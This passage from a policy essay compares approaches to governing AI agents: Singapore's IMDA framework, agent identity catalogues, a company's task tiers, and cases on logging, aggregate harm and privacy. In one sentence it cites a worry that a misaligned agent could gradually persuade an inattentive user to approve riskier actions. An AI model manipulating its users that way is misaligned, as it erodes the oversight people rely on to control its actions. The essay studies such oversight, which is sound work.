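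Singapore's framework takes nearly the opposite approach. IMDA separates autonomy from "action-space", meaning which systems an agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Its four levels of human involvement draw on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The framework lists factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and each organisation decides how to weigh them. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, and before unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could also set their own limits for purchases.

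Identity is an exception, because IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity, whatever the risk. Each identity should be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should keep all the identities in one catalogue. This is stricter than the proposal by Chan and colleagues to begin with high-impact uses, but a catalogue inside one company reveals much less than an identifier that every supplier sees.

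One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can set tiers by task. Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests, scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

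Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible. That seems too generous, because an engineer can revoke access granted to the wrong person but can't take back what that person has already read.

When Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors (The Business Times, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

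Singapore has also introduced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), which could reduce reliance on companies' scores of their own AI. Its financial regulator is developing a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before each transaction and keep an auditable record, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Such a check would use the agent's current limits, whereas a score from before release may be out of date.

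### Three difficult cases

Suppose the purchasing agent only suggests orders on Monday, but on Tuesday the owner lets it order by itself and tells it to settle a timber contract. If detailed recording starts on Tuesday, the log will lack Monday's price comparisons, which the contract is based on. A certificate would not help much either, because no outside body can reassess an agent in the middle of a job.

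Like a dashcam, which overwrites its footage unless there is a crash, the software firm could delete detailed records after a week unless the task had moved to a higher level. Even cautious users' details would then exist for a week, during which a thief or a court could obtain them. Software that the agent cannot alter should also record the change of level. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

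Small actions with a large total effect are harder to catch with tiers. Adding up each user's payments catches the forty varnish orders, but not a harm spread over many users. Suppose 100,000 workshops use the same agent, each places ten orders a month, and a hidden bias sends 3% of orders to a favoured supplier at an extra cost of £5 each. Each workshop loses about £1.50 a month, too little to set off any trigger, but together they lose £1.8 million a year.

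The remedy is to measure the stakes for the product as well as for each agent, which does not require names. Suppose the favoured supplier would normally win 20% of orders and now wins 23%. In a random 1% sample, or 10,000 orders a month, chance would typically move the share by about 0.4 percentage points, so a three-point rise would stand out. It is difficult to know that 20% is normal, though comparable orders from other firms' agents could help to show it.

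Some personal uses are sensitive even when they involve little money. Suppose a woman describes her panic attacks to an agent and asks it to book a £60 session with a therapist. On the form by Liu and colleagues, regulated data such as health records scores a 3, which puts the agent in the highest tier. The controls for that tier include continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, so she would be observed more closely because her data is sensitive. Sensitive data justifies stronger security, and IMDA's advice to restrict what an agent can access and remember suits this case better than a longer log.

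A rough calculation with invented figures shows why. If one booking in 200 goes wrong and costs her £60, and a log would recover the money half the time, the log is worth 15p per booking. If the log has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking and she would pay £500 to prevent a leak, that risk costs her 50p. She would be better off if the deployer kept no readable log, or if the only copy stayed on her phone. The clinic needs to know that it is dealing with an AI agent and whom to call if the agent keeps ringing, but it doesn't need an identifier that would let it recognise her agent elsewhere.
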